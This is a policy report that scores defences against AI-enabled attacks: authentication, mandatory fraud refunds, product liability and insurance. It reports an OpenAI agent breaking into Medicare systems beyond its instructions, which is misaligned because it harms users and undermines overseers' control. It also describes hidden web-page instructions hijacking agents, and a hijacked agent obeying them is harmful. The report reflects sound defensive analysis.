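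Defensive staffing has the best record in these cases, but that record comes from one company. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and repaired the damage before anyone knew who was responsible, which is good evidence for a score of 2 on the attribution test. The two cases together support a score of no more than 1 on the agents test, because Services Australia's security staff missed a simpler break-in.

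Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that AISI had tested, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have such a model ready before an attack. It has also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response. Both measures would be harder for a small hospital, which lacks the expertise and equipment of an AI company like Hugging Face.

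Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites, which is probably sensible because criminals will use agents too. But the potential victims would pay for it, which counts against staffing on the cost test unless developers contribute.

OpenAI had identified itself in the Medicare case, so liability did not depend on tracking anyone down. The company still faced few consequences. It apologised and promised an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026), and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly complained about the delay (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

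According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the federal police told parliament that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Hugging Face, by contrast, went to law enforcement without knowing whom to accuse. Head Topics also states that the agent broke no current law, but the government was still considering that question in October, and no court has decided it because there has been no prosecution. The Head Topics article deserves some caution because it is a compilation that the newsroom edited partly with AI.

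The case is a weak test of liability in one respect, because it caused little harm to compensate. Albanese called the incident minor for personal privacy. A break-in that exposed patient records or closed a hospital might have led to lawsuits, which would not have required a police investigation.

It is too early to judge what insurance contributed. Hugging Face wrote its report three days after the attack ended, when a claim would hardly have begun. A cyber policy might cover the outside investigators and the rebuilding. But for about a week after the attack, nobody could rule out that a foreign government was behind it, which would matter to any firm whose policy excludes attacks by states.

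### Australia's response

The Australian government commissioned a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. It has not published the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so outsiders cannot check what the recommendations are based on. The government also plans a regulator that can impose significant penalties and intends to introduce legislation in 2027.

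One recommendation is to consider requiring developers to report AI incidents within a fixed time. At present they decide for themselves, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament, and both companies said they would welcome a legal duty (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). The length of the reporting period is not yet clear. Under a three-day limit, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare break-in by 15 August, 57 days after it happened instead of 83. The limit would have removed most of the delay after OpenAI learned of the break-in, but none of the delay before that.

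Another recommendation is for the government to explore protections for developers who promptly report incidents and near misses, which might encourage companies to look harder for break-ins. Without such protections, a reporting duty could discourage a company from searching its records, since every break-in it finds could lead to a penalty.

The review also suggests considering a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose AI model engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors could then rely on the company's failure to act, without showing that anyone there wanted the break-in. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the June incident would have been covered. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too wealthy for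 fines to matter.

### If a stranger had run the agents

OpenAI could identify the agents in both cases because it ran them. It knew the Medicare agent's task, when the agent broke in and which actions went beyond its instructions. It could also cut off the source of the July attack, and says it deactivated the research model involved. Even with these advantages, OpenAI took nine days to recognise its agents in one case and up to 54 days in the other.

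If a criminal had downloaded an open-weight model and used it for the same attacks, any record of the instructions would have been on the criminal's computer. The model's publisher would have had no logs to search, no account to close and no way to take the copy back. Hugging Face would probably still have contained the attack, since its staff did that without knowing who was behind it, but OpenAI would never have made its request about the credentials. The Medicare break-in might have stayed hidden for years, because nobody would have been in a position to send the email.

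The police would still have leads. OpenAI's agents used accounts on several outside services, and those services may keep records of who connected to them. Police could also try to trace a ransom payment. Neither break-in shows how well these methods would work against someone trying to stay hidden. If the criminal used a hosted model, its provider might have useful logs, but the victim would first have to identify the provider, which Hugging Face could not do.

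Known incidents probably make attribution look easier than it is, because many became public when a developer searched its own records and came forward. An undetected break-in by a stranger would not be among them, and one that a victim detected might remain unsolved. This bias matters less for bank refunds than for mechanisms that require identifying the attacker.

The proposed Australian offence would cover companies responsible for developing a harmful model. The government has not settled the wording, but the offence might apply to the publisher of an open-weight model that a stranger misused, which would raise Kapoor and Narayanan's concern about burdening people who did not cause the harm. Prosecutors would also have to prove which model the attacker used, which Hugging Face could not establish from 17,000 recorded actions.

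## Authentication: stronger identity checks on European payments

Payments provide better evidence about identity checks than the 2026 break-ins do. European law requires banks to use a stricter check than a password for many payers, and to report fraud on payments with and without the stricter check.

### What the rule requires

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the rules for the stricter check, called strong customer authentication. It supplements PSD2, an EU directive on payment services, and covers banks and other payment firms in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The check requires at least two of three factors: something the customer knows, such as a PIN; something the customer has, such as a phone; and something the customer is, such as a fingerprint. The factors must be independent,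 so that learning the PIN doesn't help a criminal get past the phone check.

The factors together produce a code that the bank accepts only once. If an attempt fails, the bank must not reveal which factor was wrong, and after at most five consecutive failures it must block further attempts. Both rules hinder programs that guess at high speed.

For remote payments, such as those over the internet, the bank must also show the customer the amount and the payee, and the code must work only for that amount and payee. The European Commission (2018) justified this requirement by the higher risk of fraud. If a customer approves €40 to a bookshop and a criminal secretly altering the connection changes the payee to himself or the amount to €4,000, the code stops working.

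The regulation applied from 14 September 2019, but supervisors delayed enforcement for online card payments until the end of 2020. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) dates the requirement to 2020.

Banks may skip the check for a contactless payment of up to €50 if the customer has spent no more than €150 this way, or made no more than five such payments, since the last check. For remote payments of up to €30, the limits are €100 or five payments. Banks may also skip the check for transport fares and parking, repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee, payments to payees on a list that the customer set up using the full check, and transfers between a customer's own accounts at one bank. Companies can also pay without the check through dedicated payment systems that regulators consider at least as secure.

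The last exemption covers remote payments of up to €500 that a bank's software rates as low risk. A bank must keep its fraud rate under a ceiling to use it, and loses it after two quarters above the ceiling. A bank that uses an exemption is liable for any unauthorised payment, which gives it a reason to be careful.

### Fraud with and without the check

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the EBA and the European Central Bank (ECB), is the latest edition and covers payments up to the end of 2024. Fraud in 2024 came to €4.2 billion, 17% more than in 2023, or about €2 in every €100,000 that people and firms paid.

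The figures below are for 2024 and are calculated by value. A credit transfer is a payment a customer sends from a bank account, and e-money is a prepaid balance, as in some digital wallets.

| | Cards | Credit transfers | E-money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | €1.3 billion | €2.5 billion | €0.1 billion |
| Fraud per €100,000 paid | €33 | €1 | €18 |
| Share of payments with strong authentication | 64% | 77% | 70% |
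| Fraud rate within the EEA without the check | Twice the rate with it | Lower than with it | Higher than with it |
| Share of fraud losses that customers bore | 38% | 85% | 26% |

The best evidence for the identity check comes from card payments. When the shop's payment firm was outside the EEA, where the law doesn't apply, the fraud rate was three times as high without the check as with it. Card payments to recipients outside the EEA also had a fraud rate 17 times that of domestic ones.

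Credit transfers show the opposite pattern, and the EBA and ECB have a plausible explanation. Banks use the check on larger and riskier transfers, which attract criminals. The exempt transfers include those between a person's own accounts and those that companies make through secure systems, and criminals seldom attack either.

Criminals have also shifted toward tricking customers into making payments themselves. This accounted for 65% of credit transfer fraud by value in 2023 and 74% in 2024, which works out at roughly €1.3 billion and €1.9 billion. Other credit transfer fraud fell slightly, from about €0.7 billion to €0.65 billion. Tricked customers therefore account for most of the increase in all payment fraud in 2024.

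A code tied to the amount and payee doesn't stop this kind of fraud, because the customer sees both and approves them, perhaps believing that the money is going to a "safe" account his bank has opened for him. The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report*, an article on the European Payments Council's latest threat review, adds that generative AI helps criminals write personal messages in any language and pose convincingly as bank staff, police or company executives. But AI can't be the only cause of the shift to this kind of fraud, which began before the best of these tools existed.

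Customers bore most of these losses, possibly because many banks treat any payment that passes the identity check as one the customer authorised. Who should refund them is a question of liability, but a newer form of authentication may prevent some of the losses. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to offer a check that the payee's name matches the account, but the fraud figures end too early to cover it.

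### Why the comparison is not a controlled experiment

Banks and the law, not chance, decide which payments get the check, so payments with and without it differ in ways that affect fraud. On credit transfers, this makes the check look less effective than it is.

Card payments to firms outside the EEA had much higher fraud rates even when the customer passed the identity check, so the absence of the legal requirement there can't explain all of the 17-fold difference. The EBA and ECB suggest that payment firms also cooperate too little across borders.

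The card figures also combine remote and in-person payments. In 2024, €91 of every €100,000 paid remotely by card was lost to fraud, compared with €7 in person. Some payments with the check are card-and-PIN purchases in shops, and many without it are contactless purchases, so the twofold difference depends partly on the share of in-person payments in each group.

It is fairer to compare exempt remote card payments with the average for remote payments, which lost €91 per €100,000, than with the €33 average for all cards. The EBA and ECB use the all-card average, which makes most of the exempt payments look bad, since they lost between €10 and €170. Those that banks' software rated low risk lost €80 to €90, about the same as the average remote payment. Either the software is not very good at picking safe payments, or it picks them well and skipping the check raises their risk back to about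 the average.

A subtler problem is that criminals switch to payments without the check. Suppose two equal groups of payments each suffer 100 frauds, and banks then add the check to one group. If a third of the criminals there switch to the other group, the counts become about 67 and 133. The unchecked group now has twice as much fraud as the checked one, the same ratio as for cards in the EEA, although the check has prevented no fraud. British card thieves made a similar switch after chip cards arrived.

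The data also cannot show what happened when the rule arrived, because complete figures for the EEA start in 2022. The EBA concludes that the rule helped reduce fraud. This is probably right for cards, since a stolen card number is less useful to a thief who also needs the owner's phone, but the size of the effect is unknown. Banks could learn more by applying the check to a random sample of payments that qualify for an exemption.

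### How a login can resist a liar

A bank can comply with the European rule by using a password and a one-time code sent by text message, both of which a customer can read out to a caller. The rule does not require a phishing-resistant login, which would leave the customer with no secret to read out.

When someone registers with a site, their phone, laptop or security key creates a pair of matching numbers. The device keeps the private key and gives the site the public key. The public key can check signatures but can't make them. The device also records the web address to which the pair belongs. A login then works as follows:

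1. The site sends a challenge, which is a long random number that it has never used before.
2. The browser hands the challenge to the device, together with the address of the site to which it is really connected.
3. The device looks for a private key that belongs to that address. If it finds one, it asks the user for a fingerprint or PIN.
4. The device signs the challenge and the address together, producing *signature = Sign(private key, challenge, address)*.
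5. The site uses the public key to check the signature. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

A criminal might build a perfect copy of a bank's site at a slightly different address and persuade a customer to use it. The copy can fetch a genuine challenge from the bank and pass it on, but the browser gives the device the copy's address. The device has no key for that address, so it can't sign the challenge. If faulty software signed anyway, the signature would contain the wrong address and the bank would reject it. The criminal can't reuse an old signature either, because each login has a new challenge.

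The login fails even if the customer believes the lie, because the customer's judgement plays no part in checking the site's address. Other methods rely on that judgement. A customer who trusts the caller will give away a password. A one-time code expires within seconds or minutes, but that is long enough for a criminal to type it into the real site while the victim is on the phone.

Voice recognition compares the caller's voice with a recording, so a better imitation is more likely to pass. The European regulation requires a "very low probability" that a bank accepts the wrong person, but if a bank measured that probability with human impostors, it may be higher for cloned voices. Mondaq's *Reviewing EU Payments, Crypto-Assets And AI-linked Fraud Trends*, a law firm's summary of recent publications by European financial supervisors, advises firms to strengthen identity checks in their call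 centres because AI helps impersonators.

A phishing-resistant login protects only the login. Scammers can still persuade someone to approve a payment or install software that controls their computer. They can also steal the cookie that keeps a browser logged in.

### Account recovery

People lose their phones, and account recovery is often less secure than the normal login. If a hospital's help desk resets a login after a phone call, an attacker can bypass the cryptography by calling and pretending to be a doctor with a new phone. AI makes such calls easier to fake in volume. An attacker can also bypass the cryptography if a site accepts a password as a fallback.

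The European regulation requires a bank to use strong authentication when it remotely links a new device to a customer or renews the customer's credentials. A customer who has lost one of two factors may therefore have to visit a branch or use another device. But criminals can still exploit enrolment by deceiving customers. The European Payments Council's list of threats includes digital-wallet fraud, in which a criminal adds a victim's card to his own phone, often by persuading the victim to reveal a code. The criminal's phone then passes as something the customer has.

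Organisations can reduce the risk by giving each user two registered devices, so that users who lose one rarely need the help desk, and by requiring a second member of staff or a visit in person for the remaining cases.

### Agents that act with a user's login

An AI agent often works inside a browser where its user has already logged in, so the site receives a valid session and can't distinguish the agent from the user. Even the strongest login therefore doesn't help if hidden instructions on a web page hijack the agent.

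The code tied to amount and payee is more useful against a hijacked agent than against a confidence trick. The agent can fill in a payment, but the owner has to approve it on a phone that displays the details. This works only if the agent can't operate the approval screen. For devices with many uses, the regulation requires protections such as a separate secure area for the bank's software, but this requirement was meant to counter malicious software rather than an assistant to which the owner had given access. Exempt payments need no approval, so a hijacked agent could still spend small sums or pay someone on the owner's trusted list.

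A better arrangement would give the agent its own identity, and European payment rules already require something similar. Customers can let another company see their account or start payments from it, and that company must identify itself to the bank. A company that only reads account information can see the balance and the last 90 days of payments without a new check, but the customer must pass strong authentication again after 180 days. Payment firms must also keep records that let them trace each transaction. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the EU's next payments law adds a dashboard where customers can see and withdraw these permissions.

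An equivalent for AI agents might let an agent pay a named grocer up to €60 until Friday. The bank would know who ran the agent, whom it acted for and what it was allowed to do, and the customer could cancel the permission without changing a password.

Work on general standards is at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. NIST asked for comments on a proposed project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. One such standard is OAuth, which can let an app read someone's calendar without learning their password. In the same month CAISI, part of NIST, started a wider initiative on standards for agents.

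These standards will mostly help with honest operators. Criminals have no reason to register their agents, and can run them through stolen accounts or make them imitate people. A named identity also would not have prevented the Medicare break-in, which needed no login. If sites began to refuse unidentified agents, more operators would have to register theirs, but the sites would also need a way to tell agents from people who want to stay anonymous.

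### Cost and user burden

The main drawback of checking payments is the time it takes customers. In 2024 people made about 111 billion payments with cards issued in the EEA, and roughly 67 billion of them (60%) went through without strong authentication. A ten-second check on each of those would take customers another 185 million hours a year. Even if it ended card fraud entirely, it would save only about €7 for each hour customers spent. The exemptions are therefore sensible, especially for small purchases in shops, where fraud is rare.

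Biometric Update's *Elevated fraud risk brings friction back into fashion for European bank customers* reports that 78% of 6,000 adults surveyed in six countries said they would accept a slower check if it cut their risk of fraud. The survey comes from Fourthline, which sells identity checks, and saying you would wait is easier than waiting at a checkout. The EBA and ECB count fraud, but not abandoned purchases or honest people whom a check locked out.

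The rules also reduce customers' privacy. Banks must monitor transactions for signs of fraud, and those that use the low-risk exemption must consider customers' spending patterns and, in some cases, their location. This monitoring could easily flag a legitimate purchase as fraud if a customer's own AI agent made it at 3 a.m. from a data centre.

Phishing-resistant logins have upfront costs. A hospital that bought two security keys for each of 5,000 staff at €25 a key would spend €250,000, before training and help-desk time. It would need fewer keys for staff whose phones or laptops can already hold the private key. Old software that accepts only a password is a bigger obstacle, because the hospital may have to replace it or put a modern login in front of it, which can take years.

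### Scores

| Test | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agents | 1 | A phishing-resistant login should stop people and agents alike, but trials have yet to confirm this, and an agent that its user has let in can still do harm |
| Fast change | 1 | The site-address check does not weaken as lies improve, but voice recognition and codes that people can read out do |
| Breadth | 1 | The fraud data cover payments only, although hospitals and power companies can use the same kind of login |
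| Attribution | 2 | A bank can refuse a payment without knowing who is attempting it |
| Cost | 1 | The cost is moderate, and honest customers pay much of it in time and lost privacy |

Insurance claims, which a later section covers, could change the score for breadth, since they come from many kinds of business.

Fast change was the hardest criterion to score. The card fraud rate was about the same at the end of 2024 as in late 2022, even though generative AI spread widely in between, and the regulation's basic security requirements kept their 2017 wording. Because that wording specifies authentication factors rather than particular products, a bank can replace text-message codes with something stronger without waiting for a new law. But customers of slow banks remain exposed, and fraud that relies on tricking people grew quickly over the same period.

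Updating the law takes far longer than the adaptation buffer lasts. The Commission proposed the replacement for PSD2 in June 2023. Parliament's provisional date for the final vote is 14 December 2026, and The Paypers expects most of the main rules to apply from late 2028, about five and a half years after the proposal. *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026* (Sartor and Orban, 2026) puts new technical standards for strong authentication 12 months after the law enters into force. Under the existing rule, a bank with too much fraud loses the low-risk exemption after two quarters, which is faster but still longer than a four-month buffer.

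## Liability: mandatory refunds for payment fraud in Britain

When a criminal tricks someone into approving a bank transfer, an identity check can't help, and in most of Europe the customer usually bears the loss. British law has required banks and other payment firms to refund most victims of this fraud since 7 October 2024. Seers reported for Reuters in 2026 that no other country requires this.

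In Britain the crime is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud, because the customer authorises the payment and pushes the money out of the account.

### How a refund works

If a caller posing as bank staff persuades a woman to move £2,000 into a "safe" account that he controls, her bank normally has five business days to refund her after she reports it. The bank may deduct an excess of up to £100, so she gets at least £1,900. The payment firm that held the fraudster's account then owes her bank half of the refund. The firms need not refund more than £85,000 per claim, so someone who lost £120,000 may have to bear £35,000 unless the bank chooses to pay more.

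The Payment Systems Regulator wrote the rule and commissioned Frontier Economics to review its first year. According to the review, *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), the rule protects individuals, charities and very small businesses that pay through Britain's near-instant transfer system, Faster Payments, or its system for large same-day payments. Both accounts must be in the UK, and the victim must claim within 13 months. The rule excludes disputes with genuine sellers, payments for something unlawful, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and transfers between a customer's own accounts unless the fraudster controlled the receiving one.

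A bank can also refuse to refund a customer who was not careful enough. Customers must pay attention to relevant warnings, report a scam promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to a police report if the bank requires one. If a customer's vulnerability materially reduced their ability to protect themselves, the bank can't refuse on these grounds or hold back the £100.

Many large banks already gave refunds under a voluntary code. In 2023 its members refunded 68% of the money their customers lost to these scams, while firms outside it refunded 17%. The new rule therefore made the most difference to firms outside the code. It also affected any firm that received stolen money, because those firms had rarely paid before.

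### Why nobody has to find the fraudster

A victim who sues a fraudster has to find him, prove what he did and hope he still has the money. Under the refund rule, she only has to contact her own bank, which can identify the receiving firm from the payment record. The two firms have to establish that she was deceived about the recipient or purpose of the payment, but they don't have to identify the fraudster.

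This has worked on a large scale. Customers made about 438,300 claims in the 18 months to March 2026, and firms closed 82% of claims within five business days (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). Most victims would have received little if refunds had depended on recovering money from the fraudster. Frontier Economics found that banks recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims, and nothing in 72% of them.

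The firms that pay for refunds also have some control over the fraud. The sending bank can question or delay a suspicious payment, and the receiving firm can refuse or close accounts that criminals use to move stolen money. The Payment Systems Regulator's *The story so far* gives this as the reason for making both firms pay.

The victim's claim is the same whether a person or an AI system made the call. The rules are less clear if hidden instructions on a web page mislead a customer's own AI agent into sending money. The refund rule covers payments a deceived customer authorised, and other rules cover payments the customer did not authorise. A bank could argue that neither applies if the customer gave the agent general permission to spend and never saw the payment.

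### How much victims get back

The regulator reports that in the first 18 months firms refunded £316 million, or 88% of losses on the claims they accepted as refundable. The percentage leaves out other claims, so it does not show what share of all victims' losses firms refunded.

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) includes larger businesses and payments abroad. The table also includes UK Finance's figures for the first half of 2026, taken from LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026).

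| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 232,427 | 231,474 | 248,070 | 138,345 |
| Money lost | £460 million | £484 million | £576 million | £316 million |
| Money returned | £287 million | £272 million | £354 million | £206 million |
| Share returned | 62% | 56% | 61% | 65% |

By this measure, victims did no better in 2025 than in 2023. But Frontier Economics, which applied the same definition of domestic consumer fraud before and after the rule, found that refunds rose from 54% to 65% of losses.

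The type of scam explains part of the difference. In purchase scams, where the buyer pays for goods that never arrive, the share returned rose from 65% in 2023 to 78% in 2025. In investment scams it fell from 55% to 48%, while losses doubled. Many of the investment scams in the 2025 figures probably happened before the rule began, because victims can take a long time to realise that an investment is fake. The rule has therefore probably raised refunds for scams that people notice quickly, but its effect on investment scams is unclear.

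Those victims may also miss the 13-month limit. Refundee, a firm that represents scam victims, told the evaluators that people took about 18 months on average to report an investment scam, based on 594 of its cases. Its clients may not be typical, but if the average is roughly right, many people will find out too late to claim.

The share of losses refunded also varies by bank. Former members of the voluntary code refunded between 48% and 94% of losses, and other firms between 21% and 45%, although differences in record-keeping account for some of the variation. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims because the customer had been careless, while some firms never used this exception. In a January 2025 survey, only half of victims had asked for their money back.

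### Whether the rule reduces fraud

A refund moves the loss from the customer to the payment firms, but the fraudster still has the money. Fraud falls only if the firms respond to the cost by preventing more fraud.

Frontier Economics estimates that the value of these scams fell by 21%, or £73 million a year, between 2023 and the rule's first year. Losses per £1 million sent through Faster Payments fell from £181 to £116. Firms' total spending on refunds did not change, because a higher refund rate offset the lower losses. Customers therefore gained the whole £73 million, of which £39 million came from the higher refund rate and £34 million was losses that they would otherwise have borne.

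UK Finance's total rose by 19% in 2025, which seems to contradict this. But the evaluators counted scams by the date of the payment, while UK Finance counts them by the date a firm closes the claim, so its 2025 figures include many older scams. Without investment scams, UK Finance's total barely changed, from £352 million in 2023 to £355 million in 2025, but it includes payments abroad, which increased and which the rule doesn't cover.

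In its response to the evaluation, UK Finance (2026) objects that counting by payment date misses scams that victims report late. The evaluators tried to make the comparison fair by counting only scams reported within six months, in both periods. This works if the mix of scams stayed the same, but if criminals moved from quick scams to slow ones, the measure would fall even if total fraud had not changed.

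It is also hard to say how much of any fall the rule caused, because it applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. The best evidence is that the firms with the most to lose improved most. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%. Some of this difference would probably have appeared without the rule, since firms tend to return to more typical rates after an unusually bad year. Interviews also suggest that the rule had an effect. One firm outside the old code called it "the main driver behind the investment" in its new fraud controls, which included delaying risky payments and monitoring incoming money.

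Some criminals probably moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses on consumer payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the rule.

Losses in the first half of 2026 were 22%, or about £57 million, higher than a year earlier. The growth rates in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Authorized Push Payment Losses Surge 22% as Fraudsters Steal £660m* (2026) imply that investment scams account for about half of the increase. Nearly all of the rest came from purchase scams and scams that ask for a fee in advance. Victims tend to notice these sooner, so old cases are less likely to explain that part of the increase. The rule probably reduced fraud in its first year, but the effect may be fading as criminals adapt.

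### Careless customers, small firms and platforms

A common objection is that people will take less care with their money if they expect a refund. Firms rejected about 3% of claims for lack of care, and the regulator sees no sign that customers have become much less careful. But banks told Frontier Economics that it is hard to reject claims on this ground even when they think a customer was careless, so the low rejection rate is weak evidence. More importantly, only 24% of consumers in the January 2025 survey knew about the rule, and people are unlikely to become careless because of a refund they've never heard of. Carelessness could still increase as more people learn about the rule. False claims by people who were not victims account for 0.5% of claims by value, although some firms suspect more than they can prove.

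Small firms have a stronger complaint. Most firms' refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but one firm's rose by 2.6%. Others worry that the cost will keep new firms out of the market, or lead firms to refuse customers who seem risky. But some firms had far worse controls than others. Before the rule, incoming fraud as a share of total payments was 25 to 40 times as high at the firms with the highest rates as at those with the lowest. Smaller firms could have a lower cap on refunds, but this would give criminals a reason to open accounts with them.

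The cost to firms as a whole is easier to assess. Fraud prevention and claims handling cost them an extra £44–56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million:

73 − 56 = 17 and 73 − 44 = 29

Scams that were reported late may also have fallen, which would add £18 million. But if the rule caused the entire £39 million increase in scam payments abroad, the net result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. The evaluators think the true figure is higher because AI and online shopping would otherwise have increased fraud. This is plausible, but they could not measure this effect.

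Banks object most strongly to paying for crimes that begin elsewhere. UK Finance reports that 66% of cases in 2025 began online and 17% by phone or text message, yet only banks and payment firms have to refund victims. The online cases tend to be small and make up only 32% of losses. UK Finance represents the firms that pay, but the objection is reasonable because a bank can't take down a fake advert. When UK Finance shared intelligence with a large platform in a trial, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts.

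UK Finance wants platforms to contribute money and online marketplaces to verify sellers. The Payment Systems Regulator agrees that technology and telecoms companies must do more, and in *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* it promises data at the end of the year on which platforms fraudsters use. Charging platforms for individual scams would be harder than charging banks, because somebody would have to prove where each scam began, and victims do not always know. A general levy would avoid this problem but give each platform less reason to improve.

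### EU product liability for software

The British rule works partly because a bank transfer leaves a clear record of who sent money and who received it. Most harm involving AI leaves no such record, so the victim has to prove more. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, for example, generally requires claimants to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused their damage. The directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. In 2023, the US National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed making software makers liable.

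Liability under the directive is strict, meaning that the victim need not prove carelessness. Suppose that a hacker exploits a flaw in an insulin pump whose AI software sets the dose, and the pump gives its owner too much. She must show three things:

1. **Damage that the directive covers.** This includes death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Property and data used only for work do not count.
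2. **A defect.** The pump was less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A court can consider the product's cybersecurity and its ability to keep learning after sale.
3. **A causal link.** The defect caused the overdose.

She may need internal records to prove this. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and the court will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It will also presume a defect if the pump did not meet mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove it.

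She doesn't have to find the hacker. A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. This makes the directive more like the British refund rule than a lawsuit against a criminal, but she still has to identify the product and address what went wrong inside it.

The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable as well, which settles a question that *MacPherson v Buick* left open in 1916. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control is also treated as its manufacturer. These rules should help when several companies have contributed to the same AI product.

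Many victims of AI-enabled attacks still could not use the directive. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a man who sends £5,000 to a criminal using a cloned voice could not claim it from the maker of the cloning software. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not have claimed for the July break-in. A privacy breach alone is not enough, so a leak of patient records would qualify only if it caused another kind of damage. These victims would have to rely on other laws, which often require proof of fault.

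Claims over open-weight models would be harder still. The victim would have to identify the model, which Hugging Face could not do in July, and then argue that it was defective rather than doing what its user wanted. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and courts may have to decide when this exemption covers a model published by a company. Unless a country has removed the defence, manufacturers can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers might use this defence often, because they do not fully understand how their models will behave.

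### When the firm can't pay

Liability can only take what a firm has. Suppose that a safety measure costing £1 million a year would cut the yearly chance of a £10 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. It would prevent an average of £100 million in harm a year, so it is well worth buying. For a company with £50 million in assets, however, the calculation is:

saving to the company = fall in probability × the smaller of harm and assets = 1% × £50 million = £500,000

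The measure costs the company twice what it saves, so a company that cares only about money won't buy it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. The problem is worst for small developers whose products could do enormous damage, and strict liability doesn't solve it.

Payment fraud rarely raises this problem because it causes many small losses. The average case in 2025 cost about £2,300, and no firm has to refund more than £85,000 per claim. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that the rule had driven firms out of the market. The good results are therefore weak evidence of how liability would work after an AI-enabled attack that shut down a power grid.

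The 1985 law let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products with the same defect, as long as the cap was at least €70 million. The new directive removes this option, which helps victims of large companies but not victims of companies that are insolvent and can't pay. When the company is insolvent, the directive allows but does not require countries to compensate victims through special funds, preferably without public money. Governments could also require risky companies to buy insurance, although this would help only up to the policy's limit.

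### Scores

| Test | British refunds | EU product liability | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agents | 1 | 1 | Neither depends on whether a person or an agent attacked, but nobody has a separate record of how they work against agents |
| Fast change | 1 | 1 | British refund rates have held steady while scams moved outside the rule; the EU's broad definition of a defect may age well, but courts have yet to test it on AI |
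| Breadth | 1 | 2 | Refunds cover many scams but only in payments; EU courts have applied the 1985 law to products as different as pacemakers and coffee machines |
| Attribution | 1 | 1 | The victim must identify a firm that has to pay, but not the attacker |
| Cost | 1 | 1 | Costs fall largely on firms that could prevent harm; British benefits may barely exceed them, and the EU's are unknown |

Attribution is much easier in practice for a scam victim than for someone harmed by an AI system, although the two scores are equal. The scam victim already knows her bank, while the other person may need months and a technical expert to work out which company to sue. Liability that depends on finding the attacker would score 0.

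Both designs took years to put in place. The British regulator consulted on its plans in 2021, about three years before refunds became compulsory. The European Commission proposed the new directive in September 2022, more than four years before it will take effect, and AI products already on the market by then will remain under the 1985 law.

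## Insurance: cyber policies and their exclusions for state attacks and AI

Liability gives a company with £50 million in assets little reason to prevent a £10 billion disaster, but compulsory insurance could change this. If the yearly chance of disaster is 2% and the law requires the company to carry £2 billion of cover, a fair premium is £40 million a year. The company would then buy a £1 million safety measure that halved the chance, because its premium would fall by £20 million. This works only if an insurer will sell the policy and can tell whether the company has taken the measure.

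### How insurers can reduce harm

Suppose a firm has a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million to a break-in. Its fair premium, ignoring the insurer's own costs, is $10,000. If a $3,000 security measure halves the chance and the insurer lowers the premium to match, the firm saves $5,000 on its premium, or $2,000 after paying for the measure. If the insurer charges every firm the same, the measure doesn't lower the firm's premium. Insurance can then make firms less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard.

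Insurers can also refuse to cover firms that lack certain precautions, send inspectors, and compare thousands of claims to learn which precautions work. Lior (2022), in *Insuring AI*, treats such conditions as a form of regulation. Lior would rather extend existing policies to AI than invent new ones. Britain took this approach in 2018 when it applied ordinary motor insurance to self-driving cars.

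Fire insurers used several of these methods during the Industrial Revolution. Factories concentrated far more risk in one place than workshops had, and from the 1790s premiums on textile mills often failed to cover the losses. According to *Innovating Liability* (Lior, 2023), insurers collected new information, adjusted their premiums quickly and influenced the materials and design of new mills.

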